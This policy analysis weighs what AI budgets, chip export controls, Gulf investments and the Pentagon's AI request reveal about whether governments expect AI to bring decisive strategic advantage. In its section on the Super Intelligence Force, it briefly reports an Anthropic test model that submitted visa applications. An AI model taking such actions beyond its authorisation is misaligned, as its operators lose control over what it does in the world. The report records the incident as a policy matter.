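The war has both helped and threatened the Gulf states' AI plans. The UAE got easier access to chips by helping Washington, but hosting American forces and data centres gave Iran more reasons to attack them. Yet neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has abandoned its plans.

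### Access, returns or leadership?

A government that wanted assured access to AI would make long-term deals with the leading supplier and put computers on its own soil. One that wanted a return on its investment would spread money across rival companies and rent its data centres to whoever paid well. One that wanted to lead in AI would concentrate on one laboratory it controlled, keep the best models secret and try not to depend on another country's chips.

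The evidence is weakest for the idea that the Gulf states are buying leadership in AI. MGX has backed three competing American developers and controls none of them. The UAE accepted American terms on who may use its chips, and gave up Chinese partners who might have offered an alternative. Saudi Arabia's 2020 target was to rank in the top fifteen, which also falls short of leadership.

The size of the campus could be a sign of larger ambitions. Five gigawatts would be enough to train very advanced models, and the UAE could seize the campus because it is on the country's own territory. The UAE's armed forces may also want AI for a temporary military edge over Iran. But a seizure would probably end the supply of new chips and endanger the alliance that protects the country. It would also leave the UAE with hardware that falls behind within a few years, and without most of the researchers who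 know how to build the models.

Much of the evidence is consistent with the Gulf states investing for profit. MGX's outside backers presumably want profits, and its other holdings include a drug-discovery company and data centres in the United States. Humain's latest expansion with Nvidia is for 84 megawatts of computing capacity, of which 50 are for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). The first customer for Humain's Red Sea campus is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, describes AI services as a possible export industry, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

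But besides profit, the UAE evidently values having the computers at home and being important to Washington. If profit were the deal's only purpose, MGX could have bought shares in American companies without bringing thousands of chips to a site within range of Iranian missiles. A pure investor would also hesitate to give up business with China.

Most countries pay American companies to use their models over the internet, which doesn't require investments like these. The UAE seems to want access that will continue in a crisis, through local machines that can handle secret data and a supplier with money and customers in the country. American companies with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi have a reason to lobby for chip shipments to continue.

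The access explanation fits the UAE well. Saudi Arabia seems more interested in renting out data centres to build an industry for after oil, and Qatar seems more like an ordinary investor seeking a return. These aims overlap, and the same data centre can serve all of them.

None of this shows that Gulf rulers doubt AI will bring decisive advantage, since states too weak to win it may sensibly not compete. If they thought an American company or the American government might soon dominate the world, they would want to be the winner's ally, and owning shares in several leading laboratories would be a reasonable extra precaution. But the shares would be worth only as much as the winner allowed, so rulers who believed this should care more about the alliance. The UAE has pursued both, which is as consistent with that belief as with hopes of ordinary profits.

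The investments may also buy influence over the companies. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) criticises Anthropic for warning about repressive governments' use of AI while accepting money from one. A holding of a few per cent wouldn't normally let MGX direct the company's research, but a large repeat investor can expect the company to hear its views.

### Can the United States take the access back?

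The UAE's access depends on rules that Washington can change quickly. The July rule took effect on the day it was released, without public consultation, and the Commerce Department could reverse it in the same way. Saudi companies don't have the UAE's exemption and still need licences.

In November 2026 the department tightened its rules to require a licence for the advanced chips that data centres use to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that many people expect Congress to look closely at how the administration controls chips. The rule makes it harder for Gulf data centres to replace American customers with Chinese ones.

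After a cut-off, the UAE could at first keep using the chips already in Abu Dhabi, but it would struggle to finish the campus or replace old equipment, and American companies might withdraw their newest models and technical support. The UAE could retaliate by holding back investment or military cooperation, but that would hurt the United States much less than losing its chip supply would hurt the UAE's AI plans.

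G42 and Core42 face the nearest deadline, 6 April 2027. Unless they "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to keep their licence-free status. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the rule doesn't define that phrase. It could mean just moving a headquarters. It could also require American owners, in which case Abu Dhabi would have to choose between controlling its national AI champion and keeping that company's easy access to chips.

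## What do export controls, permits, procurement and other tools reveal about what governments believe?

Permission to import American chips was probably worth more to the UAE than any grant the United States could have offered, and it cost the US Treasury almost nothing. Governments have many other non-budgetary tools, such as banning exports, approving power plants quickly, putting their own orders at the front of a factory's queue or stopping scientists from travelling abroad. A government could believe that AI will bring decisive advantage, pursue that advantage mainly with these tools, and have an AI budget that looks far too small for that belief.

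### How an action can show belief

Most of these tools are also useful to a government that only wants jobs or cheaper electricity. An action is evidence that a government believes AI will bring decisive advantage if the government has to give up something significant to take it, and if doing so makes sense mainly given that belief.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a government believes AI will bring decisive advantage. The government speeds up permits for data centres, which 90% of believers would do, but so would 60% of non-believers. The observer should raise the estimate only to 27%. If the government instead makes a sacrifice that 60% of believers but only 10% of non-believers would make, the estimate should rise to 60%. An action that believers are less likely to take than non-believers should lower the estimate.

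Patell and Guest review why costs make a signal credible. For example, mobilising troops in a crisis shows resolve because it is expensive. They distinguish costs that a government incurs once, keeps incurring, can partly recover later, or incurs only if it breaks a promise. An export ban has a continuing cost because it reduces sales for as long as it lasts, while the cost of buying shares can be partly recovered. They also warn that a state's aims can change when its staff change, so an action taken in 2022 may be weak evidence of what the people in charge in 2026 want.

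### Chip controls since 2022

US chip export controls come closest to passing this test. The table shows the main changes, the latest being the November 2026 rule.

| Date | What the United States did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covered the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply | Tighter |
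| December 2024 | Added more equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announced worldwide chip licensing and a control on AI models | Tighter, but dropped in May |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, another chip designed to comply | Tighter |
| August 2025 | Agreed to allow H20 sales for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| November 2025 | Suspended controls on affiliates of blacklisted firms for a year | Looser |
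| January 2026 | Let companies apply to sell the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| July 2026 | Let approved buyers in the UAE import chips without a licence | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes most of these rules, including *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The November 2025 suspension appears in the Federal Register (2025).

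The clearest figures for lost sales come from the H20 ban. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated the whole Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion.

Nvidia bears most of this cost, but the government also loses tax revenue. If a full ban cost American companies $50 billion of sales a year, at a 60% profit margin and the 21% corporate tax rate, the Treasury would lose about $6 billion a year. That is slightly more than all US contracts and grants for AI in 2024. A full ban could be one of Washington's largest contributions to an AI race, though it would not appear in any AI budget. The real loss is probably much smaller, because chips are scarce and Nvidia can sell many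 of them to other customers.

The controls are weaker evidence on the second part of the test. They make sense for any government that worries about Chinese weapons, codebreaking or surveillance. The United States restricted technology exports to communist countries throughout the Cold War, and the first AI chip rule came out nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT. A few weeks before that rule, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including computing. A large lead could mean a decisive strategic advantage, but a temporary military edge would be reason enough for the controls.

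Enforcement of export controls has also been weak for a technology that might give one country a decisive advantage. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), one and a half times the planned power of Stargate UAE. BIS had about $190 million in 2025 to enforce all export controls. Doubling that budget would have cost less than half a per cent of what the Pentagon later requested for its AI arsenal.

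### Selling the H200 to China

The H200 is a powerful chip for training and running AI models, though no longer Nvidia's best. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell H200s to China and began to judge each application separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions:

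- Sales to China must not delay any American order or use factory capacity needed for chips for American customers.
- Total shipments of a chip to China must not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

The chips also had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them. This avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which had made the earlier 15% deal legally doubtful.

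The Trump administration seems to have wanted the sales to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

The sales were nevertheless slow to start, mostly because of China. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending on 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced in November that it was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress didn't explain why. The tariff on those sales would be at most $600 million, which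 is very little money to accept for improving a rival's chance of permanent dominance.

Defenders of the sales make a serious argument that if Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which can spend the profits on better chips and eventually export them. They also argue that the sales will keep Chinese engineers writing software for American chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of the H20 in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Huang said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). BIS also argues that its conditions prevent China from overtaking the United States in computing power.

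The contest model helps show when this argument works. If two equal rivals each spend the model's optimal amount, an extra dollar of effort by one costs the other a dollar in expected winnings. Suppose a Chinese company buys $100 of Nvidia chips. If Huawei's chips are nearly as good, the purchase might add only $10 to China's total effort. The United States would lose $10 and collect a $25 tariff, so it should sell even if it firmly believes in the prize. If there is no good substitute, and China has skilled researchers waiting for computers, the same chips might add $200, and the United States would lose far more than it collected.

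Chinese companies evidently want Nvidia's chips, since Beijing has had to restrict how many they import. This suggests domestic alternatives are not yet good enough and that the sales would help China substantially.

The case for selling chips to China also depends on how long the contest will last. If it will last for decades, it could be worth letting China have some chips now to slow Huawei down and keep the option of cutting China off later, although chips already delivered would keep working. If AI could give one country permanent dominance within a few years, the chips China receives now matter most and Huawei's chips of 2035 hardly matter. The 50% limit would let China buy one H200 for every two that American customers bought. This would not give China a third of the world's computing power, because the United States also has many newer chips, but it would be a big concession in a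 close race.

The H200 policy is the best evidence in this record that the administration did not expect AI to bring a decisive advantage soon. The policy fits much better with a contest for market leadership, in which selling to a rival country's companies is normal.

### The November 2026 rule

The latest rule, by contrast, tightens controls. A Chinese company that can't buy restricted chips may still be able to rent them over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The new rule requires a licence for anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies "significant" computing power. It took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain licences.

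Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, at one site or across several linked sites. That is about 760 H200s, based on Nvidia's published specifications. DeepSeek trained its December 2024 V3 model on 2,048 chips of similar power, so the rule covers projects well below the scale of today's largest training runs. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies operating there. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled in the first weeks, though some of the delayed business could still go ahead.

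The rule on AI chip sales abroad is meant to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to a passage quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). This stated aim is unusually close to denying a rival a decisive advantage. Of all the actions described here, this may be the one a government would most want to take if it believed AI would bring such an advantage.

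But the rule also has more ordinary explanations. Huang had resigned days earlier in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, and this put pressure on the administration to act. Trump was also preparing for talks with Xi, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted, and he could trade away new restrictions. For example, BIS issued the affiliate controls in September 2025, and the administration suspended them six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China.

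Officials may also disagree with one another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS had hurried to approve chip sales in the summer and then had to publish restrictions written by others in the autumn, so it would be a mistake to attribute both actions to one belief.

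### Permits, shares and compulsory powers

Inside the United States, the government's main tool is permission to build. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres, generally those costing at least $500 million or needing more than 100 megawatts. He also told them to offer federal land for these projects. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private companies could build data centres and power plants.

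If a data centre would make $3 billion a year in profit, getting it approved a year earlier would be worth about that much to its owner. But this help costs the government very little, and Trump's order has plenty of other justifications. It also covered pipelines, power lines and chip factories, and the administration had declared an energy emergency on its first day, partly to help oil and gas companies. A government that expected only jobs and tax revenue from AI might issue the same order.

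In August 2025 the government also bought about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that Intel was due to receive under the 2022 chips law, and the rest from a programme for making secure military chips. The government received shares it could later sell in return for money it had planned to give away, so the deal may have cost taxpayers less than the original plan. Intel was struggling and made few of the chips used to train advanced AI, and the government agreed not to take a seat on its board. The purchase looks like industrial policy, intended to keep chip factories in the United States in case a war cuts off supplies from Taiwan.

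The president could go further under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. A 2023 Biden order used the law to make companies report on their largest training runs, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. The 2024 commission's proposal to give AI supplies the highest priority rating would also have used the law's powers. A government racing for a decisive advantage could use them to reserve chips and electricity for one national project, but the administration has mostly left companies to compete for both.

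In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The threat shows that officials thought the models were useful enough to consider compelling the company. The later decision is harder to reconcile with a belief that a few months could decide the AI race, because it pushed away one of the country's leading AI developers over contract terms.

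### Who guards the most advanced models?

If an AI system could bring permanent dominance, a copy of it would be among the most valuable things a rival could steal. A government that believed this would want strict security at AI companies and a legal claim on their best models, including unreleased ones.

The United States briefly moved in that direction in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. Weights are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the rule also set minimum security standards for some approved data-centre operators abroad, which were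 due to apply from January 2026.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out that some older restrictions survived. For instance, Chinese companies operating outside China still needed licences for advanced chips. But the control on weights never came into use, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished it.

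That abolition is telling because BIS did not have to remove everything. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept one of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions and the worldwide reach of its chip controls. On the same day, it made renting American chips harder for Chinese companies and removed the export control on models trained on such chips. The administration might reply that AI companies already guard their weights for commercial reasons, and that an export licence wouldn't stop a thief. But keeping the control would have taken little effort, and a government that feared losing a decisive weapon would probably want it.

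Rivals can also copy a model without stealing its weights, by training their own model on the answers of a stronger one. This is called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

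The advisory cost the government almost nothing and could be explained as a way to protect American companies' business. It may even be evidence against a decisive advantage. An unnamed US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, though two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one of several factors. If the official is right, a leader that sold access to its best models could not keep a long lead without much better defences.

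### The June directives and the Super Intelligence Force

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order and a national security memorandum that both pressed agencies to adopt AI quickly. Lackey noted this push when he found no dedicated money for AI software in that month's emergency budget request. Faster adoption could give the military a temporary edge and make other agencies more efficient. It would also fit a diffusion strategy, since agencies would be using technology that companies had already developed. An order to adopt AI, without new money to pay for it, is weak evidence that a government believes AI will bring decisive advantage.

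Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs it, and the other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The members also include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

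The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. It adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. Trump's announcement named no budget. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) describes avoiding too many rules as another aim.

The Super Intelligence Force's first decisions mostly concerned safety. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force asked the president's science advisers to study cyberattacks, biological threats and control over AI models. Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government about hacks and other incidents. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies that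 they would not tolerate late notification, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

The companies' own promises are voluntary. In September their chief executives signed an accord with the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". As Patell and Guest explain, a promise is credible when whoever made it would lose a lot by breaking it, and the main penalty for breaking the accord seems to be embarrassment. Nothing in the force's work, as Stan describes it, gives the government any claim on a model that a company has built but not released.

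Appointing such senior people to the task force suggests that the White House takes AI seriously. Their time is scarce, and a president who thought AI was a minor technology would not put the director of national intelligence in charge of the group. But governments often respond to difficult policy problems with a few months of study and a report, as this one has with its four-month review. The best evidence of what the administration believes will come after February, when it has to decide whether the report justifies new powers or money.

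### China's restrictions

China has restricted mineral exports mainly to retaliate. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced tighter controls on chip-making equipment and memory, China banned exports to it of gallium and germanium, which are used in some chips. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China restricted exports of seven rare earths. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls, which give special scrutiny to exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses.

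Those October controls could have slowed American AI development, and they targeted technologies that matter in a race. But China suspended them the next month, in the same truce in which the United States suspended its controls on affiliates. Each government gave up a tool that could hold back the other's AI industry for a year in exchange for relief on trade. That is ordinary bargaining, though both may have felt they had little choice, since American factories needed rare earths and Chinese companies needed American technology.

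Restrictions on people may be more revealing. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Other reports that year described DeepSeek employees having to hand in their passports. The policy has a real drawback, because scientists kept at home find it harder to learn from foreign colleagues. A government racing for a decisive advantage would want to protect what its scientists know, but Beijing might also just fear losing talented people to American companies, or having one of them arrested abroad during a trade dispute. Beijing has allowed DeepSeek to release open models, which give away much more than a few conversations at a conference would.

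Of all its restrictions, China gives up the most by limiting purchases of American chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Beijing was approving H200 imports case by case, and each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion Nvidia reported for the quarter, so buyers may not have paid for most of them, or the number may be too high. If the number is right, those unused chips have as much raw computing power as all seven of the EU's planned gigafactories would have together at their minimum sizes.

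Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, so a government that thought the next two years would decide the AI contest should have let them buy American chips. Beijing seems to care more about giving Chinese chip makers a protected market. Someone who believes AI will bring decisive advantage could still defend keeping American chips out, because Washington can stop sales at any time and a country that depends on its rival's chips can't win. But that defence only works if the contest lasts long enough for China's own chip makers to catch up.

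## How large are these sums beside GDP, private investment and past crash programmes?

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of US GDP. US government contracts and grants for AI take about 0.02%. The Pentagon's full AI request for 2027 would have come to nearly half the share that each of those programmes took. Five American technology companies may spend the equivalent of 2.6% of US GDP in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips.

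### The four cases on one scale

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, is the usual measure for comparing spending by countries of different sizes. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected a 2026 GDP of $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.7 trillion for China, according to Коваленко's *World’s largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Consolidates Its Position Among the World’s Top 20 Economies* puts Saudi Arabia's GDP at $1.32 trillion, and *List of countries by GDP (nominal)* puts the UAE's at $601 billion. The EU's GDP was $21.2 trillion in 2025, according to Trading Economics' *GDP (current US$)*.

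| Actor | Granted or deployed per year ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Requested or announced per year ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Quality of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.9 | 0.02% | 58.5 | 0.18% | Good for 2024 awards, but without secret contracts. The request is the Pentagon's alone and includes command networks. |
| China | 7.7 to 18 | 0.04% to 0.09% | 35 | 0.17% | Poor. The first figure covers share purchases up to 2023 in loosely defined AI firms. Up to $20 billion of the second is bank loans. |
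| European Union | 3.3 | 0.02% | 7.3 | 0.03% | Fair. Some money may count twice, and most national programmes are missing. |
| UAE | Not published | – | 10 | 1.7% | Poor. This is the most MGX planned to invest, including outsiders' money. |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.3 | 0.25% | 18 | 1.4% | Poor. The first figure includes loans and a deal between two state companies. The second assumes that Humain builds its 6 gigawatts over ten years. |

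The EU's first figure includes about €1.4 billion a year from the EU and its member states for supercomputers and AI factories, and about €1.5 billion from Horizon Europe for AI research. The total is €2.9 billion, or $3.3 billion at $1.14 to the euro, which is 0.016% of the EU's GDP of $21,240 billion. The announced figure adds the planned doubling of Horizon Europe's AI spending and €2 billion a year for gigafactories.

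China's announced $35 billion combines a fifth of the Bank of China's five-year pledge, a fifteenth of the third chip fund and the amount that AI might get each year from a fully funded venture fund. It also includes money for car and phone chips. The deployed figure, however, leaves out research grants and government purchases of AI. Adding the highest estimates that Beraja and colleagues cite for those would bring China to about $34 billion a year. Even this generous count is only 0.16% of GDP, less than half of 0.4%.

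Qatar is missing from the table because its sovereign wealth fund doesn't publish its part of each funding round.

The Gulf states rank far ahead by share of GDP. That measures how much of its income a country commits, but not how much it can build, since a chip costs about the same in Abu Dhabi as in Texas. As a share of the UAE's GDP, MGX's $10 billion is four times what the Manhattan Project took of US GDP at its peak, yet it would pay for only a third of the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus.

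### What the bomb and the Moon landing cost

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the time | $1.9 billion to $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion to $25.8 billion |
| Total in recent prices | About $36 billion | About $309 billion |
| Cost in the peak year, at the time | About $0.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Peak share of US GDP | About 0.4% | About 0.4% |
| The same share of US GDP in 2026 | $127 billion | $127 billion |
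| Whole programme, scaled to today's economy | About $260 billion | Nearly $1 trillion |

Published totals for the Manhattan Project and Apollo differ mostly because they cover different periods and costs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* counts $1.89 billion through 1945, while the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives $2.2 billion through 1946. For Apollo, the Congressional Research Service uses NASA's total of $19.4 billion. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead.

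Sources also disagree about the Manhattan Project's peak year. Brookings puts it in 1944 and the Congressional Research Service in 1946. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the Congressional Research Service also says that the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. Those shares imply that federal spending was about 40% of GDP, as it was in 1944 and 1945 but not in 1946. Monthly figures in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* also peak around 1944. The $0.9 billion in the table is 0.4% of that year's GDP of roughly $225 billion.

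Today, 0.4% of GDP would be between $100 billion, the round number Chessen and Martell used, and $127 billion, based on the IMF's projection for 2026. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) gave $122 billion for the Manhattan Project. They gave $244 billion, or 0.8% of GDP, for Apollo because they counted everything NASA did. The Congressional Research Service's figure for all of NASA in 1966, $4.5 billion, implies a share of only about 0.6%. Someone who wants AI budgets to look small can therefore compare them with 0.8% of GDP instead of 0.4%.

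Adjusting for inflation gives a much lower benchmark than comparing shares of GDP. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) puts the Manhattan Project at roughly $36 billion in today's money, less than the $46 billion the Pentagon requested for its AI arsenal. But the American economy was much smaller in 1945, and the same share of GDP today would be about $260 billion, nearly six times the Pentagon's request. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society calculated that Apollo's share of GDP would have equalled $655 billion in 2020, and the economy has grown by about half since then in current dollars. The question here is how much a government was willing to give up, and shares of GDP measure that better than inflation-adjusted costs, which are useful for measuring what it bought.

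The Manhattan Project is a fair comparison for data centres because it was mostly construction. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) finds that about 80% of the money went on plants to make uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Los Alamos, the laboratory where the famous physicists worked, received 4%.

### Defence budgets and company spending

Defence budgets show how much governments will pay each year for security when they are convinced they need it. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts US defence spending this fiscal year at roughly $1 trillion. That is about 3% of GDP and 170 times the government's AI awards in 2024. To match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, the United States would have to spend an eighth as much on AI as on defence.

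The gap between defence and AI spending is also large in the EU and China. EU countries spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024, over a hundred times the EU's yearly AI funding shown in the table. China's official military budget was about $250 billion in 2025, at least 14 times what its state funds invested in AI companies in an average year. Outside estimates of its military spending are higher.

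American companies are spending on a scale that only defence budgets approach. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds up the capex plans of five of them for 2026.

| Company | Capex planned for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Up to 205 |
| Microsoft | About 170 |
| Meta | Up to 145 |
| SpaceX, which includes xAI | Up to 88 |
| Total | Up to 828 |

Companies have already spent much of this money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) counts over $515 billion spent by the first four companies by the end of September, including $210 billion in the third quarter. At the third-quarter rate, they spend as much in three days as the US government awarded for AI in 2024, and as much in nine days as it awarded from 2013 to 2024. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, and several banks expect AI-related capex to reach that level.

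The $828 billion overstates American spending on AI, though, because it includes Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets and satellites. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of capex in the third quarter. Some of the data centres are in other countries, and many of the computers in them do ordinary work such as storing files. But even if only a sixth of the companies' capex went towards building more advanced AI in the United States, it would match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

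US private investment in AI, meaning the money that investors put into AI companies, was $285.9 billion in 2025 according to Stanford HAI, or about 0.9% of GDP. Adding it to capex would count some money twice, because a young AI company may raise $10 billion from investors and spend most of it renting computers that Microsoft or Amazon bought. *Economic impact of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP.

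### Four ways to count the Pentagon's arsenal

The American figure depends most on how one counts the $46 billion for the AI arsenal, which the Pentagon tied to a budget bill that never came. The table adds this sum to the $12.5 billion the Pentagon requested for other AI work and command networks.

| Treatment of the arsenal | Pentagon total for 2027 ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Share of the Manhattan Project's peak |
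|---|---|---|---|
| In full, as requested | 58.5 | 0.18% | 46% |
| Spread over five years | 21.7 | 0.07% | 17% |
| At the most the Senate's draft could contain | About 22.5 | 0.07% | 18% |
| No money for it | 12.5 | 0.04% | 10% |

The five-year period is an assumption. In early December 2026, the last row was closest to the truth, but even that row assumes that Congress grants everything else the Pentagon requested.

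The full request looks much more like a crash programme as a share of federal spending than as a share of GDP. The government spent about $7 trillion in fiscal 2025, so $58.5 billion would be 0.8% of the budget, close to the 1% that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Apollo took 2.2%. The Manhattan Project's share was low because the war had made the rest of the budget enormous. As a share of the economy, the request is less than half the size of the Manhattan Project. These comparisons apply only to the amount requested.

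### Why the peak can mislead

A programme's peak spending can be identified only afterwards. The US government's first payment for uranium research, in early 1940, was $6,000. Anyone who judged the government's beliefs from that budget would have correctly concluded that it had no serious interest in an atomic bomb at the time, but that conclusion would have been badly wrong by 1944.

Spending on the atomic bomb followed evidence that one was possible. President Franklin Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942 and final approval that December, the same month that physicists in Chicago produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Within two years the project's contractors employed about 125,000 people. The original estimate for 1942 to 1944 was only $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Roosevelt did not set out to spend 0.4% of GDP. By February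 1944, congressional leaders had given the War Department effectively unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about.

Apollo also grew quickly, with its funding rising tenfold within a few years, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. A fair comparison would therefore set today's AI budgets beside both programmes' early years as well as their peaks. People who think AGI is close will say that AI is past the stage the bomb had reached in 1942, since the systems already work and keep improving. Sceptics can answer that nobody has shown a decisive strategic advantage is possible, however good the systems get. There was also a clear test of whether the bomb worked, but people don't agree on what would count as AGI.

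But the Manhattan Project spent heavily before success was certain, so its history doesn't justify waiting for certainty. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it was spending $100 million a month in mid-1944, when one uranium plant kept breaking down, another lacked a crucial component, and it was still doubtful that there would be a bomb in time for the war. The government was paying for several routes in case some of them failed. By Wellerstein's figures, the two main uranium plants each took about a quarter of the money and the plutonium works another fifth. The government also paid for heavy water plants, mainly as a backup. By contrast, the Pentagon argued for its AI arsenal partly on the grounds that buying centrally would avoid duplication. That is good management, but a government in a desperate hurry would probably pay for some duplication on purpose.

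The war also made 0.4% of GDP easier to spend. Taxes and borrowing had already risen, the government controlled scarce materials, and the public didn't know about the project and so couldn't object. The bomb was cheap compared with the rest of the war effort; the United States spent three times as much on tanks, according to Brookings. Apollo is the better precedent for a peacetime government, since Congress debated it openly and paid for it year after year. Both programmes made things that only the government wanted to buy, so they depended on public money in a way that AI doesn't.

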